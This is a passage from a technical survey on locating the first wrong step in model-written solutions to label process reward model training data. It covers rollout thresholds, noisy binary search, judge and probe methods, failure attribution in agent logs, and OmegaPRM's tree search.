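Zhang and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every problem, which may explain why their finding that PRMs got worse as the cut-off for a positive label rose seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' result. If the completer solves a problem only 30% of the time, a fixed cut-off of 50% rejects most sound prefixes, while a relative cut-off of half the completer's rate on the bare problem would be 15%. Zhang and colleagues also used eight rollouts per step, too few to apply a low threshold reliably. Neither group tested the other's rule. For a developer with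 eight rollouts per test, accepting a prefix if any rollout succeeds is still the better-supported choice, and a relative threshold becomes worth trying with several dozen.

Ding and colleagues also divide by the bare problem's success rate, but they use the result as a soft label, and only for steps close to the located error. They run rollouts only on wrong solutions to problems that the completer solves often enough. Together, these measures reduced the share of noisy labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama as the completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen. Part of the reduction probably comes from leaving out hard problems, which also removes their typical errors from the training data.

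### Discarding rollouts that revise the step

A threshold on the number of successful rollouts doesn't account for how they succeeded. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes using a language model to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The baker's rollout that reaches 39 by adding a thirteenth bag would then count as a failure for step 3. That would leave step 3 with no successes, and the search would locate the error correctly.

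The paper compares the resulting labels with human ones on test data from PRM800K, using seven Qwen models as completers. Plain hard labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps. After a 7-billion-parameter judge removed the self-corrected rollouts, agreement was 67% to 69%. The gain was largest for general-purpose completers and smallest for models specialised in mathematics. Before this filtering, labels from a general-purpose completer with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels less often (63%) than those from mathematical models with 1.5 billion (66% to 67%), so a larger completer doesn't guarantee better labels.

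Even after correction, the labels differ from the human ones on about three steps in ten. The method can only reclassify successful rollouts as failures, so it can't correct the label of a sound prefix from which every rollout fails. It may create more such prefixes if the judge mistakes an ordinary double-check for a correction. It also adds work to each test, because a judge must read every successful rollout.

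### Keeping only labels that a judge confirms

A judge can also locate the error in the original solution independently, as in Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter. Keeping only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts locate the error at the same step can catch both early and late shifts, as long as the judge doesn't make the same mistake. The filter kept about 40% of solutions, so each usable one required about two and a half times as many rollouts as an unfiltered one, plus the judge's computation.

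Wang, Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea outside mathematics, to operations research problems, but they compare labels one step at a time. They followed the OmegaPRM method to produce more than 550,000 step labels, had GPT-4o check each step's variables, constraints, code and output, and kept the steps where the two labels matched. This is a weaker requirement than agreement on the position of the first error. If the first error is at step 4 according to the rollouts and at step 6 according to GPT-4o, the labels for steps 1 to 3 still match, so those steps are kept.

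A consensus filter probably also removes a larger share of solutions to hard problems than to easy ones, because both rollouts and judges make more mistakes on hard problems.

### Noisy binary search

The remedies so far change the labels or the test. Another remedy changes the search so that it never rules out a step completely. *Noisy binary search* keeps a probability for every possible position of the error and updates them all after each test. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes the standard version, which goes back to Burnashev and Zigangirov in 1974. This version assumes that each test is wrong with the same probability, ½ − *ε*, independently of the others. The search tests the position that splits the total probability as evenly as possible. It then multiplies the probabilities on the side the result favours by 1 + 2*ε* and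 those on the other side by 1 − 2*ε*.

Suppose the tests are wrong 20% of the time, so *ε* = 0.3 and the factors are 1.6 and 0.4. In an eight-step solution, each step starts with a probability of 1/8. If the prefix ending at step 4 fails, the update is:

| Possible first error | Before | Factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of steps 1 to 4 | 0.125 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Each of steps 5 to 8 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

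Ordinary binary search would have set the second row to zero. Here the later half keeps a total probability of 0.2. If a new set of rollouts from step 4 then passes, all eight steps return to equal probabilities.

With *n* positions and a permitted failure probability *δ*, Burnashev and Zigangirov's theorem, as Gretta and Price state it, says that the expected number of tests need not exceed

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\log_2 n + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta} + \log_2\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\right)$$

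Here *C* is the information, in bits, that one test provides. It equals 1 − *H*(½ − *ε*), where *H* is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no result is. A test that is wrong 20% of the time provides only 0.28 bits. For eight steps and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives about 30 tests, compared with three when no test is wrong.

Plain repetition does better at this size. Running each of the three tests seven times and taking the majority result uses 21 tests and misidentifies the first wrong step in just under 10% of cases. In Gretta and Price's experiments, their own, more general algorithm beat repetition only from about 1,000 positions upwards, far more than the steps in a typical solution. At a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples.

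The assumption that tests are wrong less than half the time can also fail. With *r* = 0.05 and 32 rollouts, a flawed prefix passes 81% of the time, so repeating the test only raises the search's confidence in the wrong step. Gretta and Price's more general setting suits rollouts better. The success probability can differ from one position to the next, and the search looks for the point where it crosses a chosen target, much like Sun and colleagues' threshold. However, the probability must change in only one direction along the solution, and this requirement fails when a model goes wrong and later corrects itself.

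For short solutions, the most useful output of noisy binary search may be the probability that each step is the first error. If no step reaches, say, 0.8, a developer could discard the solution instead of training on a label that is close to a guess.

### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Noisy labels would matter less if a PRM could learn to see past them. The expert labels in ProcessBench make it possible to check. The test set has 400 solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, written by twelve different models. For each solution, a PRM must name the first wrong step or accept the whole solution. Zheng and colleagues combine two accuracies into an F1 score:

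$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here *a* is the percentage of erroneous solutions in which the PRM marks the exact step of the first error, and *b* is the percentage of correct solutions it accepts. A PRM scores zero if it accepts every solution or always marks the step just after the first error. The score is therefore a strict test for PRMs trained on slightly shifted labels.

Zhang and colleagues, who belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, trained four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on differently labelled data. For the second and third, they used identical solutions and changed only the source of the labels, from rollouts to a 72-billion-parameter judge. The F1 scores were:

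| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best score on grade-school problems but fell far behind on the two Olympiad-level sets. The comparison with the judge is the cleanest because both methods labelled the same solutions. The human-labelled data differs in its problems and solutions as well as its labels, but it did better overall with less than a third as many examples, all from MATH.

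The two accuracies behind the scores suggest why hard problems are a weakness. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts accepted only 54% of correct solutions, while those trained on judge and human labels accepted 95% and 86%. A PRM would be expected to reject sound work if many sound steps on hard problems had failed the rollout test in its training data. But the Math-Shepherd PRM accepted 95% of correct solutions and located only 4% of the errors, so early shifts in the located step cannot explain every failure.

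Rollout labels often miss errors in solutions that still reach the right answer, because binary search skips these solutions and exhaustive rollouts tend to mark their flawed prefixes as correct. On such solutions, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 3.8% of the errors, while the one trained on human labels located 38.2%.

The ranking changes when the PRM is used to choose the best of eight solutions. Averaged over seven mathematical test sets, PRMs trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels chose correct answers 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for the human ones. The differences are small, and taking the most common answer gave 66.2%. Rollout labels train a PRM to predict success, which is useful for selecting answers, so a good result on this task is weak evidence that the PRM can locate errors.

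The remedies improve ProcessBench scores. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, discarding self-corrected rollouts raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. The score reached 57.4 after three further rounds in which the PRM replaced labels that differed strongly from its own predictions. Ding and colleagues reached 56.8 with 101,000 solutions labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about the same score as they report for a PRM trained on human labels. Despite the similar averages, their PRM accepted only 45% and 53% of correct solutions on the two Olympiad-level sets, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted more than 86% on each.

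Combining rollouts with a judge gives the best results. With 100,000 solutions, Ding and colleagues' rollout labels scored 60.8 when cleaned with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 52.5 when left as they were. After consensus filtering, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released scored 73.5, while the judge they used as the filter scored 61.2. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, though, the filtered data performed about as well as the judge's labels alone, and the rollouts helped by making a smaller dataset sufficient.

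*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, and the Qwen team's PRM was strongest overall. Judges have also improved. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 in Zheng and colleagues' tests when they simply asked it to find the first error, higher than any of these PRMs. A developer who can afford a judge that good has less need of rollouts to locate errors, although rollouts still provide a check against a known answer that doesn't depend on the judge.

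### Auditing a sample

The values of *p* and *r* differ between models and datasets, so published error rates are a poor guide to a new project. A developer can measure them on about 200 wrong solutions before labelling the rest:

1. Sort the problems into four bands by how often the completer solves them from scratch, and draw equal numbers of wrong solutions from each.
2. Have annotators mark the first invalid step without seeing any rollout results. Zheng and colleagues' procedure is a good model. Three experts label each solution, and up to two more join until three agree. At their discard rate of about 30%, a final sample of 200 requires nearly 290 at the start.
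3. Run the search with the planned settings and subtract the human position from the located one. Negative numbers are early shifts and positive numbers late ones.
4. For each solution, run 64 new rollouts from the prefix just before the human-marked error and 64 from the prefix that ends with it. The success rates are estimates of *p* and *r*, and the total cost is 25,600 rollouts.
5. Read some of the successful rollouts from flawed prefixes to see whether the completer corrected the mistake or reached the answer by luck.

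The two formulas then give the rates of false verdicts for any number of rollouts. With *p* = 0.4, *r* = 0.15 and eight rollouts, the test fails 2% of sound prefixes and passes 73% of flawed ones. More rollouts under the same rule would pass even more flawed prefixes, so the developer should try a relative threshold, a filter for self-corrections or a judge. If instead *p* is 0.05 and *r* is close to zero, the test fails 66% of sound prefixes with eight rollouts and 19% with 32, so more rollouts or a stronger completer would help.

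These calculations should use each solution's own rates and average only the results. If half the solutions have *p* = 0.02 and the other half have *p* = 0.78, using the mean of 0.4 gives a failure rate of 2% for sound prefixes. The actual rate is about 43%, with nearly all the failures coming from the solutions with *p* = 0.02.

A sample of 200 gives percentages accurate to within about 7 points, and a band of 50 gives percentages accurate to within about 14, which is enough to tell whether early or late shifts dominate. Having the annotators record the type of error would also help. In a check of 60 ProcessBench cases, Ding and colleagues' PRM was right on 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors. The annotators should also read some solutions with correct answers, because the search accepts all of these without testing them.

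## Long solutions in which the model corrects itself

Binary search looks for a single boundary, with recoverable prefixes before it and unrecoverable ones after it. Solutions from reasoning models may not fit this pattern, because these models write thousands of tokens before they answer and often go back and change earlier steps. A solution can then look unrecoverable at one point and recoverable again a few steps later.

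Researchers disagree about how often such repairs happen. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, argue that correct and incorrect steps often alternate in long working, so the steps after the first error should not all be labelled wrong. They had a judging model distinguish steps that build on a mistake from steps that follow its correction, and trained a PRM on 1.7 million samples labelled this way. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), which plants calculation and reasoning errors at the start of solutions, reports that models typically carry an early mistake through to the end, in which case binary search is safe to use.

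### A recovery that binary search misses

The following eight-step solution is constructed for illustration. In step 4 the model misreads a condition. In step 5 it rereads the problem and returns to the right approach. In step 7 it forgets a case, never notices, and gives a wrong answer. Rollouts produce these estimates:

| Prefix ends at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
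| Estimated success rate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best estimate from here on | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Binary search tests step 4 first, gets only failures and discards the second half. Steps 2 and 3 pass, so it puts the first error at step 4. However, the model could still reach the right answer after step 6. It permanently loses that ability at step 7. The result also depends on where the search begins. Under Sun and colleagues' rule for easier problems, the search would test step 6 first. That step passes, so the search would end at step 7.

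A human annotator would also choose step 4, because it is the first invalid step. But labelling every step after it as wrong would train a PRM to penalise step 5, where the model repairs its mistake.

If the policy is also the completer, the zero at step 4 is only an estimate, since the policy wrote step 5. Suppose it writes such a correction one time in 50. The success rate after step 4 is then at least 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, and at a rate of 0.006, all eight rollouts fail about 95% of the time.

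Large recoveries of this kind should be rare. The success rate of a prefix is the average of the success rates after every possible next step *s*, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each one:

$$p_t = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{prefix } t)\; p_{t+1}(s)$$

Probabilists call such a sequence a martingale, and a standard result says the chance of it ever rising from a rate *p* to a higher rate *q* is at most *p*/*q*. A rate of 0.006 therefore reaches 0.3 at most one time in 50. This bound doesn't apply if another model completes the prefixes, or if the rollouts have a tighter length limit than the original solution.

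Apparent recoveries are much more common. If a prefix has a success rate of 0.25, all eight rollouts from it fail 10% of the time, so among ten such prefixes, the chance that at least one is wrongly scored as zero is 65%.

### Where 53,000 wrong solutions went wrong

The most direct evidence on long solutions comes from *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues. They used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Each model wrote 144,000 solutions of up to about 16,000 tokens to the same 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The 4B model got 28,699 wrong and the 8B model 24,871.

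The researchers divided these solutions at blank lines and merged neighbouring blocks until every step had at least 400 tokens. They ran eight rollouts from the bare problem, from each of the first two steps and from every second step after that. They then retested some prefixes, many of them close to the point where the solution seemed to fail, with 16 rollouts.

To allow for recoveries, Subhnil and colleagues judge each prefix by the best success rate still to come:

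$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} \hat{p}_{t'}$$

This is the bottom row of the table above. It can only fall or stay level, so it crosses any cut-off at most once. The *turning point* is the first step at which it is 0.1 or lower, which in the constructed example is step 7. The rule sorts wrong solutions into three types:

| Type | Estimated success rates | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Never above 0.1, even for the bare problem | 55.6% | 53.2% |
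| Turning point | Above 0.1 at first, then 0.1 or lower for good | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | Still above 0.1 at the last tested prefix | 5% | 9% |

The shares in the last two rows follow from the counts that Subhnil and colleagues report. Fewer than half of the wrong solutions were recoverable at the start, and the rest have no turning point to find. In a binary search on a capability gap, every test would fail and the search would end at step 1, whatever that step contained. On a near miss, it would end at the last step, or at an earlier one that got a false zero by chance.

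These shares come from hard problems and one set of rollout limits. Most of the problems are from the upper difficulty levels of a deliberately challenging dataset, so an easier set would contain fewer capability gaps. The rollouts also stopped at 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of what the original solutions could use, so a model that needed 6,000 more tokens to reach the answer was cut off first. Taking the best later estimate reduces this effect, since later prefixes leave less to write, but probably doesn't remove it.

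The number of rollouts also affects how a solution is classified. A smaller set of 4B solutions was labelled with half as many rollouts per prefix, and 815 of its turning-point solutions also appear in the main set. There, 76 of them count as capability gaps and eight as near misses, so about one in ten changed type.

Luo and colleagues' screening, which drops problems that the completer never solves from scratch, would remove many capability gaps before the search. It may also remove solutions worth searching, because a completer that never solves a problem from scratch can sometimes solve it from a correct partial solution. In *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model failed 8 of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME in all 32 attempts, but solved each of the 8 at least once when continuing from the correct opening of a failed attempt. Some of that success comes from the larger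 number of attempts, since the model made 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings, or as many as 1,024 per problem.

### How well the single-loss pattern holds

Subhnil and colleagues checked how often the turning point was also the first step with the lowest estimate, using only solutions that have a turning point. The two steps matched in only 15.4% of cases for the 4B model and 12.5% for the 8B model. They would usually match if every solution lost its chance of reaching the correct answer once and never regained it. Subhnil and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small number of rollouts, which often produces an estimate of zero followed by a higher one.

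The measured rates therefore rarely have the clean pattern that binary search assumes, but this doesn't mean that binary search would be wrong 85% of the time. It looks for a change from success to failure rather than the lowest estimate, and it tests only a few prefixes, so it encounters fewer false zeros than a full scan. The data also don't show how many of the rebounds are real repairs. Separating repairs from noise would take many more rollouts at the prefixes just before each rebound.

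Turning points also come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the solution for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Local errors seem to come much earlier. Liu and colleagues used a PRM to find the first wrong step in 3,000 failed solutions, and on average 34% of the steps came before it. The two studies used different solutions, and the PRM may have flagged some sound steps, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, if models can often recover for some time after a mistake, turning points should come later than first errors.

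The loss at the turning point is often small, because in most solutions that have one, the best remaining success rate was already low just before it. A drop from two successes in 16 rollouts to one is enough to cross the cut-off, and another set of rollouts could easily place the turning point a few steps earlier or later.

### Reading the turning point from the model's activations

Rollouts would be unnecessary if the model's internal activations showed where its solution went wrong. A *probe* is a small model trained to read such information from a larger model's activations. Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a rule that ignores the solution's content. The rule multiplies the solution's length by a fixed fraction, fitted on other solutions, and picks the step at that position. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within two steps of the turning point.

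On 2,289 solutions by the 4B model, the length rule was correct 46.9% of the time. A probe trained directly on turning points averaged 46.3% in its better configuration, and none of its ten training runs beat the rule. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe trained to predict success rates. It scored 42.9%, while the rule scored 50.3%.

Averaging five of the 4B probes did beat the rule, by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. The probes therefore seem to pick up something beyond length. Two flaws in the experiment may have lowered their scores. The researchers later found that they had read many activations from the wrong place, and for about half of the solutions, the activation used for the final step came from an earlier step. The turning points were also estimated from 4 to 16 rollouts per prefix, so even a perfect probe would disagree with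 many of them. For now, developers still have to run rollouts to locate turning points.

### Searching backwards from the end

Those rollouts take a lot of compute. For a solution of 12,000 tokens in 30 steps, the first scan under Subhnil and colleagues' plan covers 17 prefixes with 136 rollouts. If all of them run to the 4,096-token limit, they generate about 557,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues' plain binary search used about 53,000 tokens per solution on ordinary competition answers, even with 48 rollouts per test.

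Steps of 400 tokens or more also make the labels less precise. A single step can contain both a mistake and its correction, and then neither has its own label. A prediction "within two steps" may fall anywhere in a span of at least 2,000 tokens, which is longer than many complete solutions in the older datasets.

Scanning at regular intervals and then searching more finely is less likely than plain binary search to miss a recovery. Since the turning point comes right after the last recoverable prefix, the scan can start at the end and stop at the first success. Suppose a solution has 32 steps and its turning point is step 24. Testing every fourth step from the end gives failures at steps 32, 28 and 24 and a success at step 20. Repeatedly halving the remaining gap gives successes at steps 22 and 23, which leaves step 24 as the turning point.

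The backward scan takes six tests and binary search takes five, but the backward scan starts most of its rollouts near the end of the solution. If each rollout is as long as the text it replaces, then with one rollout per test the backward scan generates 43 steps of new text and binary search generates 55. The first test of the backward scan identifies near misses, because rollouts from the last prefix still succeed. Capability gaps are the worst case because the scan goes back through the whole solution without finding a success, so it makes sense to test the bare problem first.

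The method misses a recovery that falls between two tested steps, and one lucky rollout near the end can stop it too soon. The 0.1 cut-off guards against stopping too soon by requiring two successes in 16 rollouts. The saving in text is also uncertain, because a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens rechecking its work even when it starts from a late prefix.

Subhnil and colleagues tried a related search on the 818 turning-point solutions in their smaller set. The search read the stored estimates at every second step and then halved the interval that contained the turning point. It came within two steps of the recorded turning point in 80.4% of cases and read 6.6 prefixes per solution. This result shows more about how few prefixes the search needs than about its accuracy, because the search read the same estimates that had defined the turning points. Agreement would probably be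 lower with fresh rollouts.

### Rollouts for agents

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its runs can last for dozens or hundreds of steps, so a method that finds the decisive mistake would save a lot of reading. But running rollouts from the middle of a run is harder than in mathematics, because an agent's actions change the world around it. The prefix of a written solution is only text, so a completer can continue it at any time.

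For a programming agent, that world includes files, installed packages, running processes and databases. *Returning to Development States* (2026) restores all of these from a full snapshot of the agent's sandbox, the isolated computer it works on. Methods that save less can lose progress that exists only in a database or a running service. With a snapshot after every step, a developer could run the same rollout tests as on a mathematical solution. Without snapshots, the agent would have to repeat its recorded actions from the start, which works only if every tool responds as it did the first time. Neither approach can undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email or a change to somebody else's website.

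Some search methods don't restore earlier states. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes one in which the agent proposes several actions, a trained critic estimates how well each would turn out, and the agent carries out only the one the critic rates highest. This improves the current run but does not measure the success rate of a prefix from an old run, so it cannot supply first-error labels.

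### Binary search by a judge

Another option is to replace the rollouts with a judge that reads the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts agreed on the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Labeling took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

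In the judge's version of binary search, a language model reads the complete log and decides whether the mistake is in the first or second half. It then reads only that half and decides again, until one step remains. The researchers compared this with asking for the step after a single reading of the log, and with showing the judge one step at a time until it reported a mistake. With GPT-4o as the judge, these were the percentages of exactly correct steps:

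| Method | Short logs, answer known | Long logs, answer known | Short logs, answer unknown | Long logs, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 12.5 | 5.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 25.5 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 24.0 | 6.9 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

The short logs have at most ten steps, and the long ones have between 5 and 130. When the judge didn't know the correct answer to the task, binary search did worse than random choice on the short logs. On the long logs, binary search used about 35,000 tokens per log, compared with 88,000 for checking one step at a time and 17,000 for a single reading. The accuracy of all three methods fell to almost zero on the longest logs.

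Binary search compounds a judge's mistakes because every decision must be right. A log of 29 steps, the average length of the long logs, takes about five decisions. A judge that chose the correct half 58% of the time would find the first error in about 7% of cases, which is close to the measured result. To find it 80% of the time, the judge would have to be right in about 96% of its decisions.

Newer judges do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on all 184 logs with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Binary search found the exact step in 31.5%, 34.8% and 37.5% of the logs, respectively, and was the best of the three original methods with each judge. It did not lead on 300 text logs from Who&When Pro, a successor with deliberately inserted errors, where it scored between 64.3% and 70.3% and a single reading of the log scored between 68.3% and 71.7%.

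Results also vary widely with the judge and the data, so a score on one kind of log may not carry over to another. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), binary search with the small model Qwen3.5-9B found the exact step in 59.9% of the logs in one dataset and 0.8% in another. On the first dataset, GPT-4o scored 9.7%.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself, which could mislead any judge. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to get back. The failed attempts are easier to see than the click, which looks harmless. A judge that chooses the half with the most visible trouble will tend to choose the later half even when the first error is in the earlier one.

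Halving the log can also separate a mistake from the evidence for it. Deng and colleagues describe a run in which one agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another overlooks an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. Once a search had narrowed this log to steps 13 to 19, the judge could no longer compare step 16 with the table. Their method keeps the connection by recording which earlier results each step uses, then tracing the failure back along those links. It found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the Who&When logs, well ahead of binary search with all three judges. *FALAT* (2026), which also searches along such links, reached 46.0% on the short logs and 29.1% on the long ones.

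Part of this advantage may disappear as judges improve. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent commercial models directly for the mistaken step. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found it in 51% of the short logs. In the long logs, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 25% and Claude Opus 5 in 36%. The long-log percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so a single log changes a score by almost four percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The study did not test binary search.

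It did test probes, with a better result than Subhnil and colleagues had on mathematics. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a simple probe found the step in 48% of the short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. These probes learned from human labels instead of noisy rollout estimates, which may have helped. But the study didn't compare them with a rule based on position, the kind of rule that the mathematical probes failed to beat.

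## Building a search tree from stored rollouts

Binary search uses each rollout once, to check whether a prefix is recoverable, and discards it. But a rollout is also a complete solution with a checked answer, and one with a wrong answer may contain a mistake that another search could locate. PRM developers need many labelled steps for each problem, so Luo and colleagues store the rollouts and start later searches from them. Their OmegaPRM algorithm arranges the rollouts in a tree and selects which one to search next.

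Their eight-step example shows how much a single search leaves unused. At eight rollouts per test, it produces 24 rollouts:

| Prefix ends at | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts | Can a later search use the wrong ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Step 6 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Step 7 | 0 | 8 | No |

The ten wrong rollouts from steps 4 and 6 start from recoverable prefixes, so each must go wrong later. The eight from step 7 start after the failure, so they have no first error left to locate.

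Searching a stored rollout takes less computation than searching a new solution because the algorithm has already tested the prefix the rollout starts from. Suppose one of the wrong rollouts from step 6 adds two steps, 7′ and 8′. One test after 7′ completes the search. If three of eight rollouts from there succeed, the first error is at 8′. These eight short rollouts label both new steps and show that, of the two continuations of step 6, only step 7 made the solution unrecoverable.

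### What the tree stores

The root of the tree is the bare problem, and every other node is a prefix that the algorithm has reached by adding steps to an earlier one. An edge between two nodes represents one step or several consecutive steps. Each node *s* keeps its text, all the rollouts sampled from it and three kinds of number:

- *N*(*s*), the visit count, which is how often the algorithm has selected a rollout from this node
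- MC(*s*), the Monte Carlo estimate of its success rate
- *Q*(*s*, *r*), a value for each stored rollout *r*

The algorithm then repeats three stages:

1. **Select.** Take the rollout with the highest score out of a pool of candidates.
2. **Binary search.** Locate the first error in that rollout. Every prefix that passes a test becomes a new node, and so does the one that ends with the error. If a new node's estimate is above 0 and below 1, its rollouts join the pool.
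3. **Maintain.** Add one to the visit count of the node that supplied the rollout, and calculate the estimates and values for the new nodes.

Construction stops when the number of searches reaches a limit or the pool is empty. Nodes with an estimate of 0 supply no candidates because their prefixes have already failed, and nodes with an estimate of 1 have no wrong rollouts. The score does not account for whether a rollout's answer is wrong, so an implementation should exclude correct rollouts from the pool, because a binary search on a correct solution has no failure to find.

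### Choosing the next rollout

The score is the sum of a value for the rollout and a bonus for its node:

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L} \qquad U(s) = c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N(s_i)}}{1+N(s)}$$

Luo and colleagues set *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.9, *L* = 500 and *c* = 0.125. The first factor of *Q* rises from 0.5 to 1 as the node's estimate rises from 0 to 1. The second factor reduces *Q* by 10% for every 500 tokens in the rollout. *U* is a version of PUCT, a rule from game-playing search that gives a larger bonus to nodes with fewer visits.

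Suppose the tree has had 16 visits in total and the algorithm must choose between two wrong rollouts of 250 tokens each. One starts from the problem alone, where 28 of 32 stored rollouts are correct and the algorithm has already searched three of the four wrong ones. The other starts from a prefix the algorithm has not visited, where one of eight rollouts is correct.

| Starting point | Estimate | Visits | *Q* | *U* | Score |
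|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare problem | 7/8 | 3 | 0.870 | 0.125 | 0.995 |
| Unvisited prefix | 1/8 | 0 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 1.017 |

The algorithm chooses the rollout from the unvisited prefix, although the completer seldom succeeds from there. This visit halves the prefix's bonus to about 0.26, so its remaining rollouts score well below the one from the bare problem.

The algorithm begins with the shortest wrong solution. Before any visits, every bonus is zero, and all the candidates start from the problem with no solution steps, so they have the same estimate and differ only in length.

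For a fixed set of nodes, the score favours rarely visited nodes at first and gradually shifts towards high-value rollouts, as Luo and colleagues say, because repeated visits reduce all the bonuses. But an OmegaPRM search often adds one or two unvisited nodes, whose bonus grows with the square root of the total number of visits. After 36 searches, an unvisited node with an estimate of 1/8 scores higher than a node with an estimate of 7/8 and one visit, if their rollouts are equally long. From then on, the estimates mainly determine the order in which the algorithm tries unvisited nodes. With these settings, the shift happens only when few unvisited nodes are left.

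### Wrong answers from nodes that usually succeed

Among equally visited nodes, the algorithm prefers a wrong rollout from a node where most rollouts are correct. Luo and colleagues call these rollouts "supposed-to-be-correct". They reason that the policy should have avoided such a mistake, so a PRM that learns to detect it will be more useful for correcting the policy. They took the idea from Lightman and colleagues, who showed annotators wrong solutions that looked convincing.

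This preference should also make the labels more accurate. A test with eight rollouts wrongly rejects a sound prefix about 34% of the time if the prefix's success rate is 1/8, but almost never if the rate is 7/8. Searches from low-estimate nodes are therefore more likely to place the error too early.

However, nodes with high estimates have few wrong rollouts to search. A node with seven correct rollouts out of eight has only one wrong rollout, compared with seven for a node with one correct rollout. Even without the visit bonus, the algorithm would soon have to move to nodes with lower estimates.

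### Differences from game-playing tree search

Luo and colleagues based OmegaPRM mainly on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go. In the usual form of Monte Carlo tree search, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, also describe for language models, the algorithm selects a path, expands the tree at its end and passes the result back up. OmegaPRM changes each stage:

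| Stage | Game-playing search | OmegaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Follows a path from the root to a leaf, one move at a time | Takes a stored rollout from anywhere in the tree |
| Expansion | Adds a position at the end of the path | Adds the prefixes that binary search has located |
| Evaluation | Estimates the value of the new position | Runs eight rollouts from each tested prefix |
| Update | Changes the statistics of every position on the path | Changes only the selected node and the new ones |
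| Output | A good next move | Labelled steps |

Two properties of language models explain these changes. First, a language model can write any number of different next steps, whereas a Go program can list all its options because there are at most 361 points on which to place a stone. OmegaPRM therefore samples a fixed number of continuations and treats them as the available options. Second, according to Luo and colleagues, sampling a complete solution takes little more effort than sampling a single step, so OmegaPRM can sample the complete solutions that binary search needs.

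The simpler update also suits the labels, because a soft label should estimate how often the policy succeeds when it continues freely from a prefix. Later searches start from continuations that the algorithm has selected, so adding their results to the parent node would bias its estimate. In a game, this bias is useful because it shifts a position's value towards the result of good play.

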